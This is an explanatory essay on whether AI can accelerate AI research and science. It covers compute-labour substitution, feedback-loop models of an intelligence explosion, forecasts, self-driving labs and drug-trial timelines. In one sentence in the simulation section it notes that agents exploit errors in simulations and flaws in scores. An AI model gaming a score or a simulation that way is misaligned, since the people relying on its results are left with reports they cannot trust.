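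A team that is short of chips can spend more time choosing its experiments. How far this can make up for the shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

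They looked at how companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. If employees become twice as expensive relative to computing power and companies then use six times as much computing power per employee, the elasticity is about 2.6, because 2^2.6 is about 6. If companies keep the amount of computing power per employee the same, the elasticity is 0.

Whitfill and Wu calculated the elasticity in two ways. One treats computing power as the input to research. The other uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model, because bigger models need bigger experiments. The table gives both results, along with some of the checks they ran.

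| Data | Computing power as the input | Large experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative elasticity is impossible in Whitfill and Wu's model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of 2.58, a company with a fixed number of chips could keep raising its research effort by adding AI labour, so runaway progress would be possible if new ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly. With an elasticity of zero, extra labour wouldn't help without more large experiments. Runaway progress would then require each discovery to make the next proportional improvement easier, and in that case human researchers could have set it off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

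The data don't show which version is right, mainly because nobody outside the companies knew how much computing power went to research. Whitfill and Wu took a reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024, one unit of research computing for every three of training, and applied it to every company and year. The number of large experiments is research computing divided by training computing, so this assumption makes the number constant. That makes it hard to estimate how companies adjust it, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong.

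Epoch AI's later estimate for the same company and year is closer to nine units of experiments for every unit of final training. An error in this ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may have changed. The result for computing power is also sensitive to how prices are calculated. A different method lowers it to 0.89, and any value below 1 means that chips eventually limit research.

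Agents could also loosen the limit by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If a run at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model assumes this ability stays fixed.

A company could measure the elasticity directly by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more chips. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using extra agents instead of extra staff. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

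### Nine hundred times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies a more extreme version of this question. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee, which would provide 900 times as much labour. The copies would run on their own chips, and the computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

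Most of the researchers expected the main constraint to be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Small experiments would gain the most, because people spend more time coding them than computers spend running them. Large experiments would gain less, and they also lose less time to bugs because teams usually find those at smaller sizes. Adapting a finished model through prompting or a little extra training needs few chips and could speed up a great deal. Robotics would still have to wait for data from the physical world.

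The table gives their estimates as speedups. The last two columns apply only to the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | AI progress overall | If experiments had no bugs | If experiments were as small as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

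Much of the disagreement is about how much computing power good judgment can save on each experiment. Researcher 3 thought a tenfold saving was possible, while Researcher 1 expected 5%. Researcher 5 expected small savings on each experiment but at least three times the progress. Those answers are hard to reconcile, because better ideas and faster coding would have to account for the rest of the gain.

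Even the highest estimate is lower than the Cobb-Douglas formula for research speedup would give. With the formula's labour exponent of 0.55, 900 times the labour would make research 42 times as fast. Part of the gap may arise because extra copies help less than extra speed, but the gap also suggests that these researchers think labour and chips are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes. The sample was only five people from the interviewers' own networks, and they were guessing about a situation nobody has seen.

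### A loop that fades and a loop that accelerates

Better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop can keep accelerating without more people or chips. In simplified form, the strength of the loop is

G = a × b × c

Here a is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when algorithms become 1% more efficient, b is the percentage by which one extra point raises research effort, and c is the percentage gain in efficiency that 1% more research effort can sustain. Progress accelerates by itself if G is above 1, but if G is below 1, it slows unless people or chips are added.

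Suppose staff and chips stay fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. If c is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then in the simplest version of the model each later doubling takes 2^(1−G) times as long as the one before.

With G = 0.6, the loop weakens over time, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. The first three doublings take 8, 10.6 and 13.9 months. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take 31 years.

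With G = 1.2, the loop accelerates. Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so the first three take 8, 7 and 6.1 months, and ten take less than four years. If G stayed at 1.2, the doublings would become so short that efficiency would reach infinity after about five years. Economists call this an intelligence explosion. In practice, something would run short and G would fall before then.

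A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up algorithmic progress considerably. If staff and chips grow at a steady rate, a loop with G = 0.6 eventually makes algorithms improve 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as without it. The rate then levels off. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, AI can progress rapidly without self-amplification, which can also begin before progress visibly accelerates. Companies that share improvements can push the industry past the threshold for self-amplification even if none of them would cross it alone.

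### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a at about 0.065 and c at about 1. The loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%, since 0.065 × 15 × 1 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

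They estimate how close companies are by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If researchers now get four times as much done, as Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026, each point has raised their output by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. That gives G of about 0.6.

This estimate is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimate their gains and because research effort includes computing power as well as labour. If the true uplift is 2 and the labour exponent is 0.55, research effort has risen only 1.46 times, or 2.4% per point. The loop would then have to be about six times as strong to sustain itself.

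But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones. A model that can finish a whole experiment saves far more time than one that suggests a few lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The loop could also weaken after a burst of progress. The agents in METR's NanoGPT test, for example, soon ran out of useful ideas. If agents improve only one of two necessary parts of training, the other soon accounts for most of the cost. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

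*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better algorithms can help, by making each agent cheaper to run or by enabling agents to do tasks that only people could do before. As in Amdahl's law, the work that only people can do limits how much research can speed up. More capable agents raise this limit, while cheaper ones leave it unchanged. The paper's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it covers only the limit from human work.

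Data could also limit the loop. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that models can produce their own training data in mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers. In other fields, they may need a new way to learn from fewer examples.

In a second, slower loop, better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, although it expects this to slow. Revenue can relieve a chip shortage only as fast as suppliers can make chips and builders can complete the data centres to house them.

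### What capability indices show

If AI were already speeding up its own development, capability indices should rise faster than the usual growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency can explain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year adds about 10 points a year, and algorithms that become three times as efficient each year add another 7. The index was rising 15 points a year in mid-2026, according to the AI Futures Project, which is slightly less than the total of 17, so the usual growth is enough to explain the rise.

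These inputs are uncertain. One recent estimate of algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would account for all 15 points without any growth in training compute. We therefore can't use the index to determine how much of the progress came from AI.

Todd notes that the index started to rise faster in early 2024, but that was a year before Anthropic released Claude Code, so coding agents can't have caused it. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

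METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the index is still the best evidence that AI contributed to the acceleration, although METR could only guess how much.

A company could provide a better test by publishing how fast its algorithms improve. For the index to rise 30 points a year instead of 15, with training compute still adding 10, algorithms would have to add 20, which means becoming about 22 times as efficient every year. If the yearly efficiency gain rose from threefold to anywhere near 22-fold while staff and chips grew at their usual rates, that would be strong evidence that AI is driving the progress.

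### Three forecasts and how they could fail

The AI Futures Project expects a rapid acceleration. It forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and the project prefers to extrapolate this factor minus 1, the part of the speedup that AI has added. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that coding uplift is 2 today, that the added part doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires an uplift of 20. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Extrapolations from revenue and from METR's time horizon give similar dates, although the same people chose the inputs for all three. Kokotajlo had already moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028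 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

These numbers are closer to Cunningham and colleagues' than they seem. If the index rises 15 points a year, Kokotajlo's inputs imply that one more point makes coding about 6% faster today and 11% faster by the milestone. Both figures are below the 15% threshold, and coding is only part of research. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derives from Anthropic's staff surveys, the later figure would be 16%. Sustained acceleration therefore also depends on AI improving other parts of research, such as choosing experiments.

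Kokotajlo's forecast is easy to test because his inputs imply a coding uplift of about 6 after one year. If careful trials at that point still found an uplift of 2 or 3, his trend would be wrong.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, expects fast progress but no intelligence explosion. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the feedback loop between AI and AI research would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: agents can automate only short pieces of research, each further gain requires more computing power and money, and the pace of progress has not yet increased. METR's later finding at Anthropic is evidence against the claim about pace, at least for that company. The clearest evidence against his larger argument would be a capability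 index that keeps accelerating for several years while staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

Noahpinion also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to proving major theorems in about three years. If he is right, a slow trend so far is a weak guide to what the next model can do. But testing a new training method may take thousands of chips, whereas the proof-checking program Lean can check a proof on an ordinary computer.

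In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* According to Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, they argue that one organisation could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and that within the next few years AI may fully automate projects that take people months. They want governments to prepare now, because it may be too late to act once an explosion begins. Pachocki and Clark work at companies that are trying to automate research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Fortune, 2026), and Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of that year.

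Their warning is about a possibility, so a few slow years wouldn't refute it. A better test would be how much faster models improve at a company whose agents can reliably complete months-long projects. If the models improved only slightly faster because a shortage of chips still delayed experiments, millions of digital researchers would be much less powerful than the warning implies.

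## Laboratory experiments

In biology, chemistry and materials science, part of each experiment takes a time set by the physical or biological process itself, which limits how much agents can speed up the whole cycle. More chips would shorten the queue for training runs, but more money can't halve the time cells take to grow.

### Seven steps at the bench

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a compound changes how skin cells mature. She designs the experiment, orders materials, prepares the cells, grows them for four weeks, measures the result, analyses the data and then usually repeats it all with some change. If an agent cuts the design from two weeks to one day, that step becomes 14 times faster, but design and growth together only fall from 42 days to 29, which is 1.45 times faster.

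The table adds invented but plausible times for the other steps, in days.

| Step | By hand | With agents | With agents and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordering | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Preparation | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Growth | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Measurement | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Analysis | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One full cycle | 61 | 44 | 39 |

Software shortens design and analysis most, because both consist of reading, calculating and writing. An agent can also fill in the order form, but the delivery time depends on the supplier. Robots shorten preparation and measurement because they can handle hundreds of samples overnight. With both software and robots, the cycle is 1.6 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the four weeks of growth limit the speedup to 61 / 28, or about 2.2.

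*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes an example of faster analysis. Researchers gave GPT-5 Pro their data on immune cells, and the model offered insights they had missed despite their expertise. They estimate that it would have saved them a long search for the mechanism. But GPT-5 Pro also proposed several experiments that they would still have to carry out before publishing.

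Agents and robots can save more time on the last step, repetition. Three rounds take the biologist 183 days by hand and 117 with agents and robots. Robots can also test many more variants in each round. If that makes the third round unnecessary, the project takes 78 days, a speedup of 2.3, which is slightly above the supposed limit. This works only if she can list the variants in advance. When the second experiment depends on the result of the first, she has to wait for the cells.

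She could also look for an earlier sign of the result. If a measurement after one week reliably predicted the outcome at four, the cycle would shrink from 39 days to 18. She would first have to grow some cultures for the full four weeks to find out whether it did.

Agents help much less in projects with little desk work. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman gives the example of a project in which AI speeds up only 5% of the work, compared with 31% of the biologist's cycle. Both examples are invented, so real estimates have to start from records of how long each step takes in a particular laboratory.

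### Where scientists say they get stuck

The broadest recent evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combines 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The researchers sorted all three using the same list of scientific tasks.

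Most of the Gemini conversations had nothing to do with science. Software removed those about schoolwork or private matters, kept those linked to occupations in which research is common, and picked out the scientific work. That left about 360,000 conversations probably about real research, according to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). The largest share of these, about 42%, concerned quantitative analysis and modelling.

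About three quarters of the scientists in the survey said AI saved them time, nearly 7 hours a week on average. In many fields, scientists spent nearly 8 hours a week on physical experiments and data collection, more than on analysis. This work was also the most commonly named constraint, chosen by 24% of scientists overall and 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

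AI also creates work, because scientists have to check its output. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves 7 hours and spends a quarter of that on checking keeps just over 5. Gamble (2026) points out in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that in fields such as biology, checking a model's output means running an experiment. To check a predicted protein function, for example, a biologist has to make the protein and test it.

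AI can still increase laboratory work by giving scientists more time for it. Scientists put about a fifth of the time they saved with AI into experiments and data collection, which added about 1.4 hours a week, or roughly 17%, to the 8 hours they already spent. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different groups. It also reflects more hours at the bench, not faster experiments.

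The survey's figures are self-reported, and nobody timed the scientists' work. Codreanu and colleagues recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Google sells Gemini, so it has an interest in reporting large time savings, though not in reporting that AI helps less at the bench. The study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, so it is hard to tell how much the backlog matters. Codreanu suspects that many of the hypotheses are worth considering, but if they are weak, little is lost by leaving them untested.

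An industry survey shows a similar gap. The Pistoia Alliance, a life sciences non-profit, surveyed 300 industry leaders, and only 1% saw AI delivering value in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material. By comparison, 54% saw value in regulatory submissions and 13% in automating workflows and experiments (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *New Pistoia Alliance survey shows just 1% of professionals report AI’s value*, in the trade magazine R&D World).

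### What a novice can't learn from a chatbot

People learn much of laboratory work by doing it. A beginner with correct instructions can still ruin a sample through clumsy handling and not know what went wrong.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for inexperience. They randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked on a series of laboratory tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

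With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Combining results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because movements are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

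Models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial didn't include trained scientists, who might get more out of the same advice. But leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge at the time, and those scores were evidently a poor guide to how much the models would help a beginner in the lab.

Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, studied experienced scientists who do physical work in laboratories and in the field. They identified three barriers to using AI in that work: the consequences of a mistake can be too serious, working conditions make AI hard to use, and models lack the practical knowledge that people rarely write down. Better models might reduce the first and third barriers. The second depends partly on equipment, since someone with both hands inside a sealed cabinet can't type a question.

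### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory avoids the problem of teaching people by having robots do the handling, while software chooses the next experiment. A typical cycle goes like this:

1. People choose a goal that an instrument can measure, such as the yield of a reaction, and list the ingredients or settings that may vary.
2. Software proposes a batch of experiments.
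3. A second program rejects any that the robots can't carry out.
4. Robots mix the samples, move them to an incubator or furnace and then take them to a measuring instrument.
5. Software converts the measurements into scores, adds them to the record and proposes the next batch.

Many laboratories use a statistical model to choose. For each untested mixture x, the model predicts a result μ(x) and gives an uncertainty σ(x). One common rule is to run the mixture with the highest value of

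Score(x) = μ(x) + κ × σ(x)

where κ sets how much the laboratory values learning about unfamiliar mixtures. Suppose mixture A has a predicted yield of 3.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and mixture B has a predicted yield of 2.7 with an uncertainty of 0.5. If κ is 0, the laboratory runs A. If κ is 1, A scores 3.1 and B scores 3.2, so it runs B. Even if B turns out badly, the result improves the predictions for similar mixtures.

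A language model can instead read the results along with published papers and propose a batch in words or code. It can draw on knowledge from outside the experiment and suggest ingredients that nobody had listed. But it doesn't automatically supply a reliable σ, which makes it harder to tell whether the model is exploring sensibly or just guessing.

A self-driving laboratory needs to measure the right thing. In 2023, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that its self-driving laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software drew up recipes based on earlier papers, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. When a recipe failed, the system tried another.

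Early the next year, a group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop argued that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns, and that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than predicted. The A-Lab team accepted that people could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots had worked quickly, but the automated analysis wasn't good enough to establish what they had made.

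### Cheaper protein from GPT-5 and robots

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave GPT-5 a goal that is easier to measure, which was to reduce the cost per gram of a protein made by cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without growing living cells, using the contents of broken-up cells (called lysate), DNA that encodes the protein, and many other ingredients. The protein glows green, so an instrument could estimate the amount from the brightness.

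In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells, each testing 78 mixtures four times. Ginkgo's robots in Boston filled the plates, usually left the mixtures to react for 20 hours, measured how much they glowed and returned the data to GPT-5. Over six months and six rounds, the system tried about 36,000 mixtures, counting follow-up tests. Only 2 of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed for the main search had fundamental flaws.

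The baseline was a recipe that another research group had published in 2025, which cost $698 per gram. GPT-5's cheapest mixture cost $422, or 40% less, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces:

Baseline: $1,676 / 2.4 = $698

GPT-5: $1,283 / 3.04 = $422

A litre of the mixture became about $390 cheaper. Roughly $330 of that saving came from using less lysate and DNA, and the robots' standard protocol kept the amounts of both constant in nearly every mixture. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients, so it probably contributed more to the higher yield than to the lower cost.

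GPT-5 was only partly responsible for the higher yield. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff improved the lysate and the DNA. The team also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the paper with the baseline recipe. Results then improved sharply, but we can't tell how much each change contributed because they were made together. We also can't calculate a speedup, because the yield was compared with another laboratory's published figure rather than with the results of a human team or a conventional search program using the same robots.

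The six rounds took six months, including two months for the last three, although each plate usually reacted for less than a day. Much of the rest of the time probably went on running dozens of plates per round and on work between rounds, when people prepared and loaded materials, corrected unreliable dispensing and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had requested. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes waited in the incubator for up to 30 hours. More robots and staff could shorten such a cycle considerably, but they would hardly help with a four-week culture.

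The cheapest mixture produced about 3 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.3 in the plates, probably because less oxygen reached it there. When Smith and colleagues tried another of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system, and that the work needed human oversight.

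GPT-5's designs were also hard to judge in advance. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored them, but some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores. The team couldn't establish that the scores helped. A laboratory that could run only a few experiments would need a much better way to choose designs.

### Ways to test more ideas

Validation capacity is the number of ideas a field can properly test in a given time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. In Sina's example, a team goes from 10 promising ideas a month to 100, but the number its laboratory can test rises only from 8 to 10. The team then tests 25% more ideas and leaves 90 untested.

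In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect physical testing to stay expensive unless somebody invests heavily in new infrastructure. They also cite a hopeful precedent in human genome sequencing, whose cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude. New technology can therefore make a slow test fast, but usually for only one kind of test at a time.

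One proposal is to offer cloud laboratories, where robots carry out instructions that scientists send over the internet, so a small team can use equipment it couldn't afford to buy. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for one called the DREAM Cloud Lab. Researchers will describe what they want a protein to do, AI will design candidates, and machines will make and test them. The plan is to test more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 205 a day.

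Cloud laboratories work best for standard procedures on small samples. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that people can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many teams. Companies are trying to widen the range of experiments. Medra's chief executive says its robots can operate more than 75% of the instruments that scientists already use, according to R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*. But somebody may still have to prepare an unusual sample or notice that it looks wrong. Customers of a shared laboratory may also have to queue, and automation does not make the cells they send grow faster.

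Contract research organisations, which run experiments for paying customers, already have trained staff and can take on work that robots can't. Benchling, which makes software for laboratory records, wants to connect AI to robots and contractors. If the biologist from the first example sent ten independent cultures to a contractor, she could have ten answers in about four weeks, plus time for paperwork and shipping. Her throughput would rise tenfold, but each answer might take longer than in her own laboratory. She would also have to explain to the contractor details that her colleagues know from experience.

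Better simulation could reduce the number of physical tests. Suppose a laboratory can run 50 four-week cultures at once and has 1,000 candidates, of which 10 work. Testing them all takes 20 batches, or 80 weeks. If a simulation keeps 9 of the 10 good candidates and only 10% of the bad ones, 108 remain, and the laboratory needs 3 batches, or 12 weeks. If it keeps the same 9 good candidates but half the bad ones, 504 remain and testing takes 44 weeks. The time saved depends mostly on how many bad candidates the simulation rules out. In both cases, it also discards one working candidate.

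Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as filters, not as replacements for experiments. A simulation is often a crude approximation, and agents can exploit its errors just as they exploit flaws in a score. Old data can show that two things occur together, but without further assumptions they usually can't show that one causes the other.

Some experiments will stay hard to arrange even with good robots and simulations. They may need a rare material or time on a large shared machine such as a particle accelerator, which takes years to build. A drug that passes every laboratory test still needs trials in patients.

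## Drug trials, regulatory approval and tests in the real world

A drug that works in cells and animals may still fail in people, so companies test it in three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a small group to check its safety and find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, they look for signs that it helps patients, and in Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. If the results are good enough, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to sell the drug.

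### How long each stage takes and how often it fails

| Stage | Typical duration | Share that goes on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, up to the first test in people | 4 to 5 years | no comparable figure |
| Phase I trial | 1.6 years | 47% |
| Phase II trial | 2.9 years | 28% |
| Phase III trial | 3.8 years | 55% |
| Regulatory review | about 1 year | 92% |

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) calculated the median trial lengths from nearly 186,000 trials between 2000 and 2015 in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*. The success rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* The discovery time is less certain because it comes from *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. The one-year review time is a rough figure for the FDA's standard process.

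Multiplying the success rates gives 6.7%, so about 15 drugs enter Phase I for every one that reaches the market. The figure was 7.9% three years earlier, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024). Wong and colleagues arrived at 13.8%, probably because they counted a missing Phase II record as a success if the drug later appeared in Phase III. They also found that only 3.4% of cancer programmes led to approval, compared with 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

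Development takes longer than the three trials added together, because a drug often goes through several trials in one phase and waits between them. The median time from Phase I to approval was 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). (IQVIA runs trials for drug companies.)

Suppose drug discovery takes 4.5 years and the rest of drug development takes 10. If AI cut discovery time to a tenth and left everything else unchanged, the total would fall from 14.5 years to 10.45, a speedup of about 1.4 times. Even instant discovery would only raise the speedup to 1.45 times.

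### What takes so long

Recruiting patients is one of the longest steps. The median time to fill a trial rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive. Part of the rise comes from a change in the mix of trials. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that recruitment for cancer trials sped up, but that these trials also made up a larger share of the total. Companies use AI to search for eligible patients, but the Applied Clinical Trials article gives no figure for the time this saves. Someone still has to explain the trial to each patient, and the patient may decline.

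The next delay is waiting for the outcome. If a trial follows each patient for a year, it can't finish until a year after the last patient joins. This delay depends more on the disease than the others do. An infection may clear up in days, while Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. AI can't make a disease progress faster, but it may help find an earlier sign of the outcome.

Manufacturing also takes time. A company has to make enough of the drug at a consistent quality and show that the drug remains stable in storage, and a 12-month storage test can't be sped up. Much of this work can run alongside the trials, so it delays approval only if the company starts late.

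Paperwork is the easiest part for a language model to speed up. It includes trial plans, contracts with hospitals, safety reports and the application for approval. More than half of the industry leaders in the Pistoia Alliance survey saw value from AI in this work, but the survey didn't measure calendar time. Finishing a document three weeks early helps only if nothing else is holding up the trial.

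Companies also take time between trials to decide whether to continue, to find money and to prepare the next study. These gaps grew by three months in 2025. They should be easier to shorten than the trials, since companies don't have to wait to see whether patients get better or worse.

So far, the clearest time savings from AI have come from individual projects in drug discovery. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, finds evidence that AI has improved success rates at small companies, but not that it has made development faster overall. The median development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025. But these figures are a poor test of today's agents, because a typical drug that finished development in 2025 had entered trials around 2015.

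### Rentosertib, from target to Phase III

No drug with both a target found by AI and a molecule designed by AI has reached the market yet. The closest is rentosertib, from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes it harder to breathe.

Insilico's software picked out a protein called TNIK, which nobody had linked to fibrosis before, according to the scientist leading the trial. A second program then generated molecules that might block it. DonanımHaber reports that Insilico finished early discovery in 18 months after testing only 78 molecules, and that the drug was ready for testing in people in less than two years instead of the usual four to five.

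The company then tested rentosertib on 71 patients in China. The trial mainly assessed safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, this capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 in those on placebo, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging because existing drugs for the disease only slow the decline in lung function. But the 71 patients were split among several doses and a placebo, so each group was small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

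The Phase III trial is much larger, with a target of 320 patients who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The main outcome this time is how fast patients lose lung capacity, according to Excélsior. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

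If recruitment takes the industry median of 16.3 months and the last patient then spends 12 months in the trial, treatment ends after about 28 months. This leaves roughly 8 to 20 months of the total for analysing the data, applying for approval and waiting for a decision. The final stage alone will take at least as long as the two or three years of discovery that AI saved the project. At the rates in the table, a drug that enters Phase III has a 51% chance of approval (0.55 × 0.92).

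### Fewer failures instead of faster trials

Because most drugs fail, companies spend much of their trial time on drugs that nobody will ever use. The table's figures give a rough estimate of how much. Every drug goes through Phase I, 47% go on to Phase II, and 28% of those go on to Phase III, so

Trial-years per approved drug = (1.6 + 0.47 × 2.9 + 0.47 × 0.28 × 3.8) / 0.067 = 52

This total measures effort, not calendar time, because companies test many drugs at once, and it assumes one trial per phase. Making every trial 20% shorter would cut it to about 42 years, while raising the Phase II success rate from 28% to 38% would cut it to about 40 years. For someone with a disease that drug after drug has failed to treat, choosing better drugs to test could therefore save more time than running trials faster.

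AI may already have improved the choice of drugs, but the evidence for this comes only from Phase I trials. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I, a much higher share than among similar programmes without AI. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few have finished Phase III to compare. The sample is small because the IQVIA Institute counted only programmes whose use of AI it could verify. Success rates for the whole industry haven't changed.

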